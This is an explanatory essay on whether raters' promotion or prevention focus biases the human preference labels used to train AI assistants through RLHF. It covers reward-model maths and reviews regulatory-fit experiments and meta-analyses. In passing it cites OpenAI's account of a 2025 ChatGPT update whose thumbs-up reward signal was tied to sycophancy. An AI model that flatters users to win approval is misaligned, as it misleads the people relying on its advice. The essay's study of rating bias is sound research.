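# Framing fit in human preference judgments of AI responses

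## How ratings train a model, and what framing fit would mean

Framing fit is a possible bias in the human judgments that developers use to train AI assistants. Developers pay people, called raters, to compare answers from a language model, then train the model to write more of what the raters prefer. A rater who thinks mostly about getting ahead may prefer an answer that emphasizes progress and achievement, while one who thinks mostly about staying safe may prefer an answer that emphasizes protection, even when both answers give the same advice. Psychologists call this match between motivation and framing regulatory fit, and have studied it mostly in persuasion experiments. No published study appears to have measured raters' motivation while they judged an assistant's answers, so framing fit in AI training remains a hypothesis.

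Suppose a user with no savings can spare £250 a month and asks an assistant what to do with the money. The assistant writes two answers. The first reads: "Set up a transfer of £250 to an easy-access savings account every payday. In two years you will have built up £6,000, enough to cover three months of expenses and keep you moving forward if you lose your job. Start this month and you will get there sooner." The second reads: "Set up a transfer of £250 to an easy-access savings account every payday. In two years you will have £6,000 safely put by, enough to cover three months of expenses and keep you from falling behind if you lose your job. Start this month and you will avoid getting there late."

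Both answers give the same sum, account, timetable and purpose. The first has an eager framing, which is wording about making things go right. The second has a vigilant framing, which is wording about keeping things from going wrong. Two responses with the same content, one framed eagerly and the other vigilantly, form a frame-swapped pair. Two raters, Ines and Karl, have to say which answer is better.

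### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It then tends to reproduce whatever patterns the writing contained, including harmful ones, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments to correct this. Raters compare responses, developers fit a scoring model to those comparisons, and they then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

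Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Raters may choose between two responses side by side, mark a point on a graded scale, or give a single response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic's early Claude research used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so every rater had to favor one response. The public model-ranking site now called Arena has let people declare a tie. Almost every developer then reduces a comparison to two labels, "chosen" for one response and "rejected" for the other.

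A rater who notices that both savings answers give the same advice can declare a tie if the form allows it. Otherwise, the rater must pick one, and the choice can depend only on wording, position on the screen and chance.

The second step turns the choices into a scoring rule. A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is meant to predict how well raters would like the response. Developers usually fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the training rule from it:

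$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

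Fitting works backwards from the choices. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss from the scores of the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model gave the chosen response a 73% chance of winning, and 1.31 if it gave that response only a 27% chance. Over many thousands of comparisons, the program adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score would not change the loss. A reward model therefore learns from the savings pair which answer raters tend to pick, but not whether either answer is good advice.

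If 60 of 100 raters pick the eager answer, the score gap that best fits their choices is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, in its favour. The gap would be the same whether those 60 found the answer clearer, liked its cheerfulness, or responded to a match with their own motivation.

In the third step the language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

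$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step. The second term is a penalty that grows as the two drift apart, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Raters take no part in this step. Their influence has already passed into $r$, which now scores responses that no rater has seen, on topics that may have nothing to do with savings. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* extends almost all of its analysis to such methods, since they too learn from human preference data. The same reasoning holds for framing fit, because a biased choice is a biased label under either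 method.

A reward model compresses many things into one number. Lambert's list includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and any influence from how the comparison was framed. The theoretical justification for using one number is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. Lambert thinks RLHF meets essentially none of these conditions, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular on complex questions. This argument does not deal with regulatory fit specifically, but it does show that the method has no built-in protection against it.

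### Where human judgments enter training in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer automatically, against a known solution or by running a test, and reward the model for passing. Where correctness is not a yes-or-no matter, they may write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model grade each response against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, though one that depends heavily on the quality of the grader. Developers can also replace human preference labels with labels from an AI system. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds automatic checks cheaper and less subjective where they exist, and considers the case for rubrics strongest in areas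 such as explanation quality, teaching and safety.

The large developers still collect human preferences. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures.

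Ordinary users supply judgments too. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. The company also compares candidate models by showing small numbers of users two responses side by side. Business customers can tune a Gemini model on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, as Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains.

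Old judgments can also affect models trained much later. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, used no new human labels. Its reinforcement learning relied on Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that another group had already released. A team that reuses a reward model in this way inherits any bias in the data behind it and has little chance of finding out who the original raters were.

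Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight human comparisons carry beside the other signals. Lambert notes that industrial RLHF is closed, so outsiders cannot check how far a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received. The savings question suggests that human comparisons are likely to matter most for choices that a program cannot verify. A program can confirm that 24 payments of £250 make £6,000, but developers turn to human taste, or to an AI grader that imitates it, to judge whether "keep you moving forward" is a better phrase than "keep you from falling behind".

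### Promotion, prevention and regulatory fit

The psychological half of the hypothesis comes from regulatory focus theory, which the psychologist E. Tory Higgins developed in the 1990s. According to the theory, people can pursue the same goal in two ways. Promotion focus is a motivational orientation towards hopes, advancement and gains, and it goes with eagerness to seize whatever might advance the goal. Prevention focus is a motivational orientation towards duties, safety and avoiding losses, and it goes with vigilance against whatever might spoil the goal. For example, Ines and Karl may both want money in the bank. Ines, who has a promotion focus, looks for an account with a better rate and takes on extra shifts. Karl, who has a prevention focus, cancels subscriptions and reads the small print for fees.

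Psychologists treat promotion focus and prevention focus as separate tendencies, so a person can be strong or weak in both. They also distinguish chronic focus, a person's lasting orientation, from situational focus, which a task or instruction induces temporarily. Questionnaires measure chronic focus. Experimenters may induce a situational focus by asking people to write about their hopes or their duties.

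Both chronic and situational focus could affect ratings. Chronic focus would differ between raters, as it does between Ines and Karl, while situational focus could change for a whole workforce at once. An instruction to catch every false or harmful statement might put Ines into a prevention focus for her whole shift. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody seems to have tested it on raters.

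Regulatory fit is the match between a person's focus and how they pursue a goal or hear it described. An eager approach fits a promotion focus, and a vigilant one fits a prevention focus. According to the theory, fit produces a sense of correctness that psychologists call feeling right. People do not always recognize where this feeling comes from, so they may treat it as information about whatever they are judging and value that thing more highly. Feeling right is different from being in a good mood. A good mood might raise Karl's opinion of both savings answers, whereas feeling right would raise his opinion of only the one whose wording suits him.

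Framing fit is regulatory fit between a rater's focus and the wording of the response being judged. In the savings case, the vigilant answer would presumably feel right to Karl because its talk of not falling behind matches how he already thinks about money, and he would take that feeling as a sign of better advice. Ines would presumably respond the same way to the eager answer. If asked why, each might sincerely say that the preferred answer was "more helpful".

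### The exact hypothesis

The hypothesis is this: when two responses have the same content, the probability that a rater prefers the eager one rises as the rater's promotion focus grows stronger relative to prevention focus. It is a claim about an interaction, which in statistics means that the effect of one variable (here the wording) depends on the value of another (here the rater's focus). A small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula makes the claim precise. For rater $i$,

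$$P_i(\text{eager} \succ \text{vigilant}) = \sigma\big(q + a + \varphi f_i\big)$$

The term $q$ is the difference in quality between the two responses, which is zero if the pair is truly frame-swapped. The term $a$ is any liking for eager wording that all raters share. The rater's focus is $f_i$, set here at +1 for Ines and −1 for Karl, and $\varphi$ is the strength of framing fit. The hypothesis is that $\varphi$ is greater than zero. Invented values of $a$ and $\varphi$ show how the cases differ:

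| Case | Ines picks the eager answer | Karl picks the eager answer |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of wording ($a=0$, $\varphi=0$) | 50% | 50% |
| General liking for eager wording ($a=0.5$, $\varphi=0$) | 62% | 62% |
| Framing fit alone ($a=0$, $\varphi=0.4$) | 60% | 40% |
| Both together ($a=0.5$, $\varphi=0.4$) | 71% | 52% |

When both effects operate, Ines and Karl both lean towards the eager answer, and the 19-point gap between them is the evidence of framing fit. The hypothesis does not require raters to make opposite choices. When framing fit operates alone, the two raters average 50%, so an analyst who looked only at averages would conclude that wording made no difference.

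The ordinary reward model works from such averages because its formula has one score per response and no term for the rater. If raters like Ines and raters like Karl were equally common, their opposite effects would cancel out. If 70% of raters resembled Ines, the eager answer would win 54% of comparisons from framing fit alone, and the reward model would learn to score it about 0.16 higher. The chosen and rejected labels would look the same as if all raters had a weak preference for eager wording.

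A general liking for positive wording is the rival explanation that most needs separating from framing fit. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that the scores of nine out of ten reward models were more sensitive to positive words than to negative ones. The paper suggests this may be because developers ask raters which response is better, not which is worse. The finding bears on $a$ but not on $\varphi$, because a reward model's scores merge all of its raters.

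One wording can also suit the subject of a question better. An emergency fund is meant to protect, so many raters, including Ines, might reasonably find that vigilant language suits it. That would lower $a$ for this question but would not change the gap between Ines and Karl, which is a good reason to define framing fit by the gap.

Framing fit also differs from the classic framing effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1981 as shifts of preference "when the same problem is framed in different ways". The usual test of one common form compares positive and negative statements of a single figure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) applies this test to language models by giving a percentage in one condition and the percentage of the opposite outcome in the other. The negative statement is expected to produce a less favourable evaluation. This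 prediction is about the average across people and would hold even if everyone had the same focus, whereas framing fit predicts a difference between people. The two are easy to confuse because persuasion researchers often use gain and loss statements as their eager and vigilant messages.

Framing fit is also hard to test because a change of frame can alter a response's substance as well as its tone. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a study of gain and loss framing in AI advice on high-stakes decisions, three annotators scored 140 pairs of responses without knowing which frame each response came from. On five-point scales, they judged that the loss-framed responses presented the proposed action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and were more directive (3.55 against 3.23), though their agreement was only moderate. If Karl preferred one of these loss-framed responses, he might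 simply want firmer guidance. A fair test needs pairs that give the same advice, like the savings answers.

Direct evidence about raters and rewording is thin. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a survey in which 15 people scored two pairs of prompts for harm on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points, and it was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. Only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on any pair, which is hard to reconcile with so large a shift in the group's mean. At most, the survey suggests that rewording can move a rating. It did not contrast eager with vigilant wording or compare raters of different focus.

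### Framing fit as a contaminant

If the hypothesis is true, framing fit is a contaminant in preference data, meaning that it influences the score but is not the quality the rater was asked to judge and is not visible in the data. Karl's instructions tell him to choose the more helpful answer for the user, not the one that fits his own concern with safety. The user who asked about savings may think the way Ines does.

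The second half of the definition separates framing fit from better-known biases such as a liking for long answers. Length can be measured from the response alone, and *Rufus-Air*, for example, added a length penalty to the reward so that the model would not gain by writing more. Eager and vigilant wording is also visible in the text, but framing fit depends equally on the rater's focus, which is missing from a standard record of the prompt, the two responses and the choice. When Ines and Karl disagree about the savings pair, the record contains one vote each way, and an analyst would probably attribute the disagreement to noise.

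The first half is open to dispute when the rater is also the user. If Karl had asked the savings question himself and clicked thumbs-up on the vigilant answer, the wording might have helped him act on the advice, in which case his click would reflect a real benefit. But the wording might equally have made ordinary advice feel better than it was, and the click would be the same.

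## Laboratory experiments on matched messages

The first test of whether regulatory fit changes how much people value an object used coffee mugs. *Transfer of Value From Fit* (Higgins, Idson and colleagues, 2003) reported five experiments in which people made a choice or a plan in a way that did or did not suit their focus, and then judged something. None used a persuasive message. A year later, Higgins and two other psychologists applied the idea to messages, and those studies come closer to the case of Ines and Karl.

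### The coffee mug experiments

The first experiment, with 85 students at Columbia University, began by measuring each student's chronic focus. The students listed three attributes of the person they hoped to be and three of the person they felt a duty to be, while a computer timed their answers. The researchers took quick answers about hopes as a sign of a strong promotion focus and quick answers about duties as a sign of a strong prevention focus.

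The students then chose a gift, a university mug or a cheap disposable pen. The researchers told half of them to think about what they would gain by choosing each item, an eager way to decide, and the other half to think about what they would lose by not choosing it, a vigilant way. The researchers had picked the two gifts so that nearly everyone would take the mug. They then showed the students a better pen, said that it cost $3, and asked what the mug cost.

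In the second experiment, 122 students could buy the mug with their own money. Each received $5 for taking part and saw an envelope containing a hidden price. Only students who offered at least that price got the mug, and they paid the amount they had offered.

| Measure and predominant focus | Average after thinking about gains | Average after thinking about losses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated price, promotion | $8.78 | $6.32 |
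| Estimated price, prevention | $5.00 | $8.07 |
| Own money offered, promotion | $4.76 | $3.11 |
| Own money offered, prevention | $2.49 | $4.68 |

Students whose way of choosing fitted their focus gave estimates almost 50% higher than the others, and offered almost 70% more of their own money. The effect came from the combination, since neither the students' focus nor their way of choosing had a significant effect alone. The term $\varphi$ in the framing-fit formula represents the same kind of interaction.

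The averages in the table are less precise than they look, because they cover only the third of students who leaned most towards promotion and the third who leaned most towards prevention. In the first experiment, each average is based on about 13 students. The main statistical tests used all the students who chose the mug and gave clear results, especially where real money was at stake.

Higgins and colleagues then tested one possible cause of the effect, a pleasant mood. In the third experiment, 42 students chose between the mug and the pen, rated their mood, and priced both objects. Fit did not improve their mood, and it was still associated with higher prices after accounting for mood. After the two who chose the pen were excluded, only 40 students remained, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on mood.

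Fit raised the mug's price by over 40%, and it also raised the price of the pen, which the students had turned down, by 24%. The pen's increase counts against the idea that students were justifying their choice to themselves, since people who do that usually value the rejected option less.

The pen result implies that, in AI ratings, fit created by a rater's instructions might raise the rater's opinion of both responses on the screen. This shared increase would cancel out in a comparison but remain in a thumbs-up or a score out of seven. To bias a comparison, fit has to come from something that differs between the two responses, such as their wording.

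A mismatch also lowered the students' prices. Across the three mug experiments, students with a stronger promotion focus gave higher prices after eager choosing and lower prices after vigilant choosing. Students with a stronger prevention focus did the reverse. If the same holds for reading, Karl would both warm to the vigilant savings answer and cool towards the eager one, and both reactions would make him more likely to choose the vigilant answer.

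### Fit from an unrelated task

In the mug experiments, the students judged the object they had just chosen, so they might have reasoned that a choice made in the right way must be a good choice. The fourth experiment removed this possibility by separating the source of fit from the object being judged. It also induced a situational focus instead of relying on the participants' chronic focus.

The researchers asked 92 undergraduates at Stony Brook to write down either a hope or a duty. The students then listed ways to make sure everything went right, or ways to avoid anything that could go wrong. They did this for two goals, then rated how good-natured three dogs looked in photographs, on a scale from 1 to 5, in what seemed to be a separate study.

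Students who had planned in a way that fitted their goal rated the dogs about 3.6 on average, and the others rated them about 3.2. The interaction was significant (p < .02), though the two comparisons within it were weaker (both p < .09). A feeling from the planning task seems to have carried over to the ratings, since the dogs had nothing to do with the plans and the students could hardly have inferred anything about the dogs from how well their planning fitted their goals.

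The fifth experiment used a judgment closer to an opinion. The researchers asked 198 Columbia students to suggest improvements to middle school, either by adding good things or by removing bad ones, and then to rate from 1 to 9 how much middle school affects later social development. Prevention-focused students averaged 7.53 after suggesting removals and 6.92 after suggesting additions. Promotion-focused students' ratings were nearly the same in both conditions, averaging 7.06 after suggesting additions and 6.99 after suggesting removals. Fit did not change how easy or effective the students found their task, so ease of listing does not seem to explain their ratings.

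These effects are much smaller than the ones on prices. Fit raised the students' price for a mug by 50%, but it moved the dog ratings by only 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale and the school ratings by about a third of a point on a nine-point scale. The students had little to go on when pricing an unfamiliar mug, whereas most people already have a view about their own schooldays. Raters who compare two answers to a question they understand may be more like the students judging middle school than those pricing a mug, but this is a guess, since no experiment has measured how much fit changes ratings of AI responses.

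### From mugs to messages

Joseph Cesario, Heidi Grant and Higgins extended the idea of fit to persuasion in *Regulatory Fit and Persuasion* (2004). In four studies, students read a message arguing for a proposal, then rated how persuasive the message was and gave their opinion of the proposal.

Of the two ratings, perceived persuasiveness is closer to a rater's judgment of an AI response, because both are judgments of a text. Opinion of the proposal is less comparable, since a reader can admire an argument and still reject what it recommends, or support a proposal despite a clumsy case for it. Cesario, Grant and Higgins conclude that fit raised both ratings across the four studies taken together, but the evidence for persuasiveness is less consistent.

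In the first study, researchers induced a promotion or prevention focus in 106 students, who then read arguments in eager or vigilant wording. The message worked better when its wording fitted the induced focus. The savings example is similar, except that Ines and Karl already have their own focus, whereas one that researchers have just induced may be unusually strong or fresh in the mind.

The second study removed that difference by measuring the chronic focus of 86 students. Fit again made the message more effective. Of the four designs, this one is closest to the hypothesis's definition of framing fit, because it combines people's lasting orientation with the wording of the text they are judging. But each student judged only one version, whereas a rater usually sees two responses side by side. Seeing both might make the difference in wording more influential, or so obvious that the rater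 discounts it.

In the third study, students did a task that produced fit or its absence before they read a message that favoured neither eagerness nor vigilance, so the feeling did not come from the message itself. The researchers also drew some students' attention to the true source of their feeling right. In the analysis of 122 people, fit improved opinions of the proposal only among students who did not get this hint.

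That result supports the idea that people mistake feeling right for a reaction to whatever they are evaluating. But the third study, which tested this mechanism most directly, found no significant effect of fit on perceived persuasiveness, the outcome that most resembles a rater's task. One possible reason is that people judge an argument by its content, while an unrelated feeling can more easily affect their opinion of a proposal. The study was not designed to test that explanation.

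The fourth study, with 94 students, looked at what happens when readers dislike a message. Fit improved ratings when readers' thoughts about the message were favourable, but lowered them when their thoughts were negative. Readers seem to have taken feeling right as a sign that their own reaction was correct, whatever that reaction was. Matching a text to its reader is therefore not a reliable way to please them, and a rater who has already spotted an error in an answer might mark it down further if its wording suits them.

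### Matches inside a message and in its delivery

*Bringing the Frame Into Focus* (2004), by Angela Lee and Jennifer Aaker, reports six experiments. Many of the messages they used were framed to match their own subject rather than a measured trait of the reader. One advertisement presented grape juice either as a source of energy, which is a promotion concern, or as protection against disease, which is a prevention concern, and described the benefit as something to gain or something to lose. The energy version was more persuasive when framed as a gain, and the protection version when framed as a loss.

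Lee and Aaker attributed the pattern to processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. A message is easier to read when its framing matches its subject, and readers seem to judge it more favourably because of that ease.

This evidence bears less on framing fit than it first appears to. An advertisement's subject can put its readers into a matching focus, and they then experience regulatory fit. But all readers of the same advertisement would tend to experience that fit, so it would change the shared term $a$ and not the gap between Ines and Karl.

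An earlier result by Aaker and Lee, described by Pham and Avnet (2004) in *Ideals and Oughts and the Reliance on Affect versus Substance in Persuasion*, is closer to the hypothesis. Aaker and Lee compared people who saw themselves mainly as independent individuals, and tended towards promotion, with people who saw themselves mainly through their relationships, and tended towards prevention. Messages about positive outcomes persuaded the independent group more, and messages about negative outcomes persuaded the interdependent group more. The difference here is between readers, although self-image is a proxy for focus, and the two groups may also differ in other ways.

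Cesario and Higgins (2008), in *Making Message Recipients “Feel Right”*, found that a speaker's delivery can create fit. Promotion-focused and prevention-focused participants watched a message delivered with either eager or vigilant nonverbal cues. When the delivery fitted their focus, participants had more positive attitudes towards the topic and stronger intentions to follow the recommendation.

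Rewording a message can change its content. For example, a reader may take "keep you from falling behind" to mean that falling behind is likely. The experiment largely avoids this problem by changing the delivery instead, so it supports the claim that manner alone can matter, even though a written answer has no gestures.

It also measured feeling right directly. Participants whose focus fitted the delivery reported more of it, and those who felt it more found the message more effective. The second relationship is a correlation, so the feeling may not have come first. People who already like a message may say that watching it felt right.

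### The strength of the statistics

The message studies share a weakness in that several of their key p-values are only just below .05, the conventional threshold for calling a result significant. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.

Several p-values close to .05 in one paper are a warning sign, although a single one is unremarkable. If experiments have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about a quarter of their significant results should have p-values between .01 and .05, and the rest should be below .01. A paper whose main results are mostly in the upper part of that range may have used samples too small to detect the effect reliably, in which case the published effects probably overstate the true one. Or the researchers may have tried several reasonable analyses and reported the ones that worked,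 which was common and largely accepted in psychology at the time. P-values alone cannot show which of these happened.

The mug paper looks somewhat stronger by this standard. Five of the nine tests of fit in its main experiments gave p-values below .01, and both tests in the experiment with real money gave values below .001. The weaker results came from the experiments on dogs and middle schools and from part of the small experiment on mood. These include the two experiments that used ordinary rating scales, the kind of measure that AI developers use. Pooled estimates and later replication attempts, not all of them successful, are a better guide to the size of the effect than any of these original studies.

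### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how a match could change a judgment. Under all of them, a rater should score a good answer higher when its wording fits. They differ on how fitting wording affects the score of a bad answer, which matters because preference data contains many bad answers.

Higgins and colleagues attributed their results to what they called value confusion, in which people mistake feeling right for a response to the object itself. If this explanation is right, fit should slightly raise ratings of every answer, including bad ones.

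The fourth study by Cesario, Grant and Higgins suggests that readers can instead take the same feeling as confirmation of their own reaction. Karl would then become more confident in his liking for a good answer and his dislike of a bad one.

The prediction based on fluency is simpler. If Karl finds the vigilant answer easier to take in and mistakes that ease for quality, he should score it higher whether or not the advice is good.

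Higgins later proposed that fit strengthens engagement. A person who is absorbed in a task responds more strongly to its object, so attractive things become more attractive and unattractive things more repellent. In *Rethinking Regulatory Engagement Theory*, Pham and Avnet (2009) accept that a limited number of experiments have found fit intensifying negative reactions as well as positive ones. But they criticise the theory for not clearly distinguishing engagement from arousal, the general state of activation that emotion researchers have studied for decades. They also note that "engagement" sometimes means a state of mind in the theory and sometimes a pattern of behaviour.

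The last candidate explanation is depth of processing, which means that a reader may work through a fitting message more carefully. Careful readers respond to the quality of the arguments, so fit would help a strong answer and hurt a weak one. This is the only explanation under which framing fit could improve the data, since a rater who reads more carefully should make fewer mistakes.

| Explanation | Good answer in fitting words | Bad answer in fitting words | Rater learns where the feeling came from |
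|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling right adds value | Higher score | Higher score | Effect should disappear |
| Feeling right confirms the reader's reaction | Higher score | Lower score | Effect should disappear |
| Fluency | Higher score | Higher score | Effect should shrink if the rater discounts ease |
| Stronger engagement | Higher score | Lower score | Unclear |
| Deeper processing | Higher score | Lower score | Little change |

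The dog experiment rules out fluency and depth of processing as complete explanations, because fit raised participants' ratings of photographs even though there was no message to read. Either process could still add to the effect when there is a text.

The reversal among readers with negative thoughts is hard to explain if fit simply adds a bonus. It favours the explanations that predict a lower score for a bad answer, but does not show which of them is correct. The mug experiments do not show this either, because a mug is a pleasant object. Pham and Avnet make the same criticism of a related experiment with mugs. Distinguishing a bonus from an intensified reaction requires testing things that people dislike, and most experiments have used things that people like.

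The best evidence for misattribution comes from drawing people's attention to the feeling. Besides the third message study, Higgins and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which students chose between the mug and the pen and then read that some ways of pursuing a goal can make people "feel right". They rated how right they felt from 0 to 6 before pricing the mug, and the effect of fit disappeared. This result counts against depth of processing, because people who are simply reading more carefully have no reason to change their judgment when someone mentions a feeling.

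It does not count against stronger engagement to the same degree. Pham and Avnet observe that arousal also stops influencing a judgment once people trace it to an unrelated source, and they see the same property in engagement. The evidence is also statistically limited, because the summary of the unpublished experiment covers only the group whose attention the researchers had drawn, and failing to find an effect in one group is weaker evidence than finding that two groups differ.

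Pham and Avnet argue that regulatory fit seems to involve more than one process, and that many of the effects credited to engagement could come from people using their feelings as information. Whether fit adds a bonus or intensifies a reaction matters for AI ratings when both answers in a frame-swapped pair give the same bad advice, such as putting an emergency fund into a lottery. Karl prefers the vigilant version as usual if fit adds a bonus, but if it intensifies his reaction, he dislikes that version more and picks the eager one.

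The sign of $\varphi$ would then depend on the quality of the answers in the pair. A study that mixed pairs of good answers with pairs of bad ones could find an average near zero even if framing fit affected every choice, so its analysts would need to examine the two kinds separately.

### Focus and reliance on feelings

A person's focus can affect their rating even without a match between focus and message. Pham and Avnet's work on advertising and judgment suggests that promotion-focused people rely more on their feelings when they evaluate something, and prevention-focused people rely more on its substance. In their 2004 paper, they reason that eager people favour quick, internal signals such as feelings, whereas vigilant people prefer information that seems safe and easy to justify.

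In their experiments, a few minutes of writing was enough to induce a focus. Forty students listed either two past and two current hopes or two past and two current duties, then said which way they leaned on choices such as whether to travel around the world or pay back their loans. On a scale from 1 for hopes to 7 for duties, students who had listed duties scored 4.52 and those who had listed hopes scored 3.63.

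In the advertising experiments, an advertisement's looks had more influence on promotion-focused people, and the strength of its claims had more influence on prevention-focused people. *Contingent Reliance on the Affect Heuristic as a Function of Regulatory Focus* (Pham and Avnet, 2009) then tested whether this extends beyond advertising.

Their first study used the television show *Survivor*. Twenty-three regular viewers gave an overall opinion of 14 contestants and, a day later, rated them on charm, cheerfulness, competence, honesty and other qualities. Qualities such as charm and cheerfulness predicted overall opinions more strongly among promotion-focused viewers, while qualities such as competence and honesty did so among prevention-focused viewers. The sample was very small, though each viewer judged many contestants.

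The second study varied feelings that had no connection with the object being judged. Sixty students described an experience that had made them feel very good or very bad, and later evaluated a book from its synopsis. Their mood affected the evaluations more when they leaned towards promotion. Students in both moods read the same synopsis, so a feeling unrelated to the book's quality clearly changed their judgment of it.

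These results make framing fit harder to detect, because differences in how much people rely on feelings could be mistaken for it. Suppose the eager savings answer is more cheerful, and everyone finds it a little more pleasant to read. Ines gives that pleasantness a lot of weight and Karl gives it hardly any. If the eager answer therefore has an advantage of 0.6 for Ines and 0.1 for Karl, they would pick it 65% and 52% of the time in the logistic model. A general liking of $a=0.35$ combined with framing fit of $\varphi=0.25$ produces the same percentages, so an analyst could not tell from these choices whether the wording matched anyone's motivation.

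A writer could separate pleasantness from framing fit by varying them independently, with a warm vigilant answer ("you can relax, knowing the rent is covered") and a dry eager one. If Ines relies only on her feelings, she should prefer the vigilant answer. If framing fit also affects her choice, the eager wording should keep some of its appeal. The mug experiments offer some reassurance, since their prevention-focused students priced the mug higher after thinking about losses. Indifference to feelings would not have produced that reversal.

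In the third study, 96 students read about a stranger and said whether their best friend should meet this person. Some read about someone energetic and charming, and others about someone unkempt who lived in a filthy apartment. The meeting was either for a date or for help with a term paper. For a date, promotion-focused students rated the charming stranger 5.94 out of 7 and the unkempt one 3.39, while prevention-focused students rated them 5.81 and 4.89. For help with a term paper, charm had no significant effect on the students' ratings, and its effect did not depend on their focus.

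People seem to use their feelings when they think those feelings are relevant. If the same is true of feeling right, framing fit should have a weaker effect when raters check a calculation and a stronger one when they pick the more encouraging reply to someone who has lost a job. This is an extrapolation, because the third study did not test feeling right, which differs from finding a person pleasant.

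A fourth study tested whether relying on feelings makes people less sensitive to numbers. In it, 108 people said how much they would give to save either one panda or four. Prevention-focused people offered about $16 for one and $41 for four, while promotion-focused people offered about $32 either way. The interaction narrowly missed significance (p = .056), though Pham and Avnet count it as support. A rater who responded like the promotion-focused donors might pay little attention to whether the benefit described in an answer was £600 or £6,000.

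Pham and Avnet also suspect that promotion focus increases reliance on feelings other than emotions, such as the sense that something is easy to process. If they are right, feeling right and fluency should both influence Ines more than Karl, and framing fit should be stronger in promotion-focused raters. The averages from the mug paper do not support this. In four of its five experiments, switching from a clashing strategy to a fitting one made a larger difference to the prevention-focused group than to the promotion-focused one. Those differences could be due to chance or a slight general preference for the vigilant strategy, but they are no reason to expect a workforce of cautious raters to be immune to framing fit.

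## Meta-analyses and replications

The original experiments on regulatory fit were small, and several of their results only just reached significance. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate, which reduces the influence of chance but cannot correct a flaw that most of the studies share. Of the two large meta-analyses relevant to framing fit, one covers all forms of regulatory fit, and the other covers persuasive messages matched to many kinds of motive, including regulatory focus. The average correlation is about .2 in both, but neither gives a separate average for people's ratings of a text.

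The correlation (r) ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value here means people responded more favourably when something fitted their motivation, and zero means fit made no difference. Psychologists conventionally call .1 small and .3 moderate. At r = .2, fit accounts for 4% of the variation in people's responses.

### The average effect of regulatory fit

The standard meta-analysis of this research, *Regulatory fit* (Motyka, Grewal and colleagues, 2014), covers effects on evaluation, intention and behaviour. An earlier working paper by much the same team, *Understanding How to Achieve Competitive Advantage Through Regulatory Fit* (Grewal, Motyka and colleagues, 2010), pooled 202 studies with 22,062 participants. The figures below come from the 2010 paper and may differ from those in the 2014 article, which sorted the studies into somewhat different categories.

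| Outcome | Number of effects | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a product, message or other object | 137 | .24 |
| Intention to act | 55 | .21 |
| Behaviour | 57 | .28 |
| Amount of processing, such as recall | 48 | .25 |
| Fluency | 15 | .31 |
| Feeling right | 3 | .27 |
| Confidence | 6 | .23 |
| Mood and emotion | 54 | .10 |

The evaluation category comes closest to a rater's task, but it combines reactions to messages with attitudes toward toothpaste, cars and many other things.

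The table also bears on the rival explanations of fit. The estimate for feeling right, the experience at the centre of the theory, is based on only three effects from 350 people. Fit had a small but significant effect on mood, which the mug experiments did not detect, so feeling right and feeling good may not be fully separate. The effects on fluency, feeling right and amount of processing are similar in size. Grewal and colleagues could not tell which of the three, if any, changes people's evaluations, because they lacked the correlations between the outcomes.

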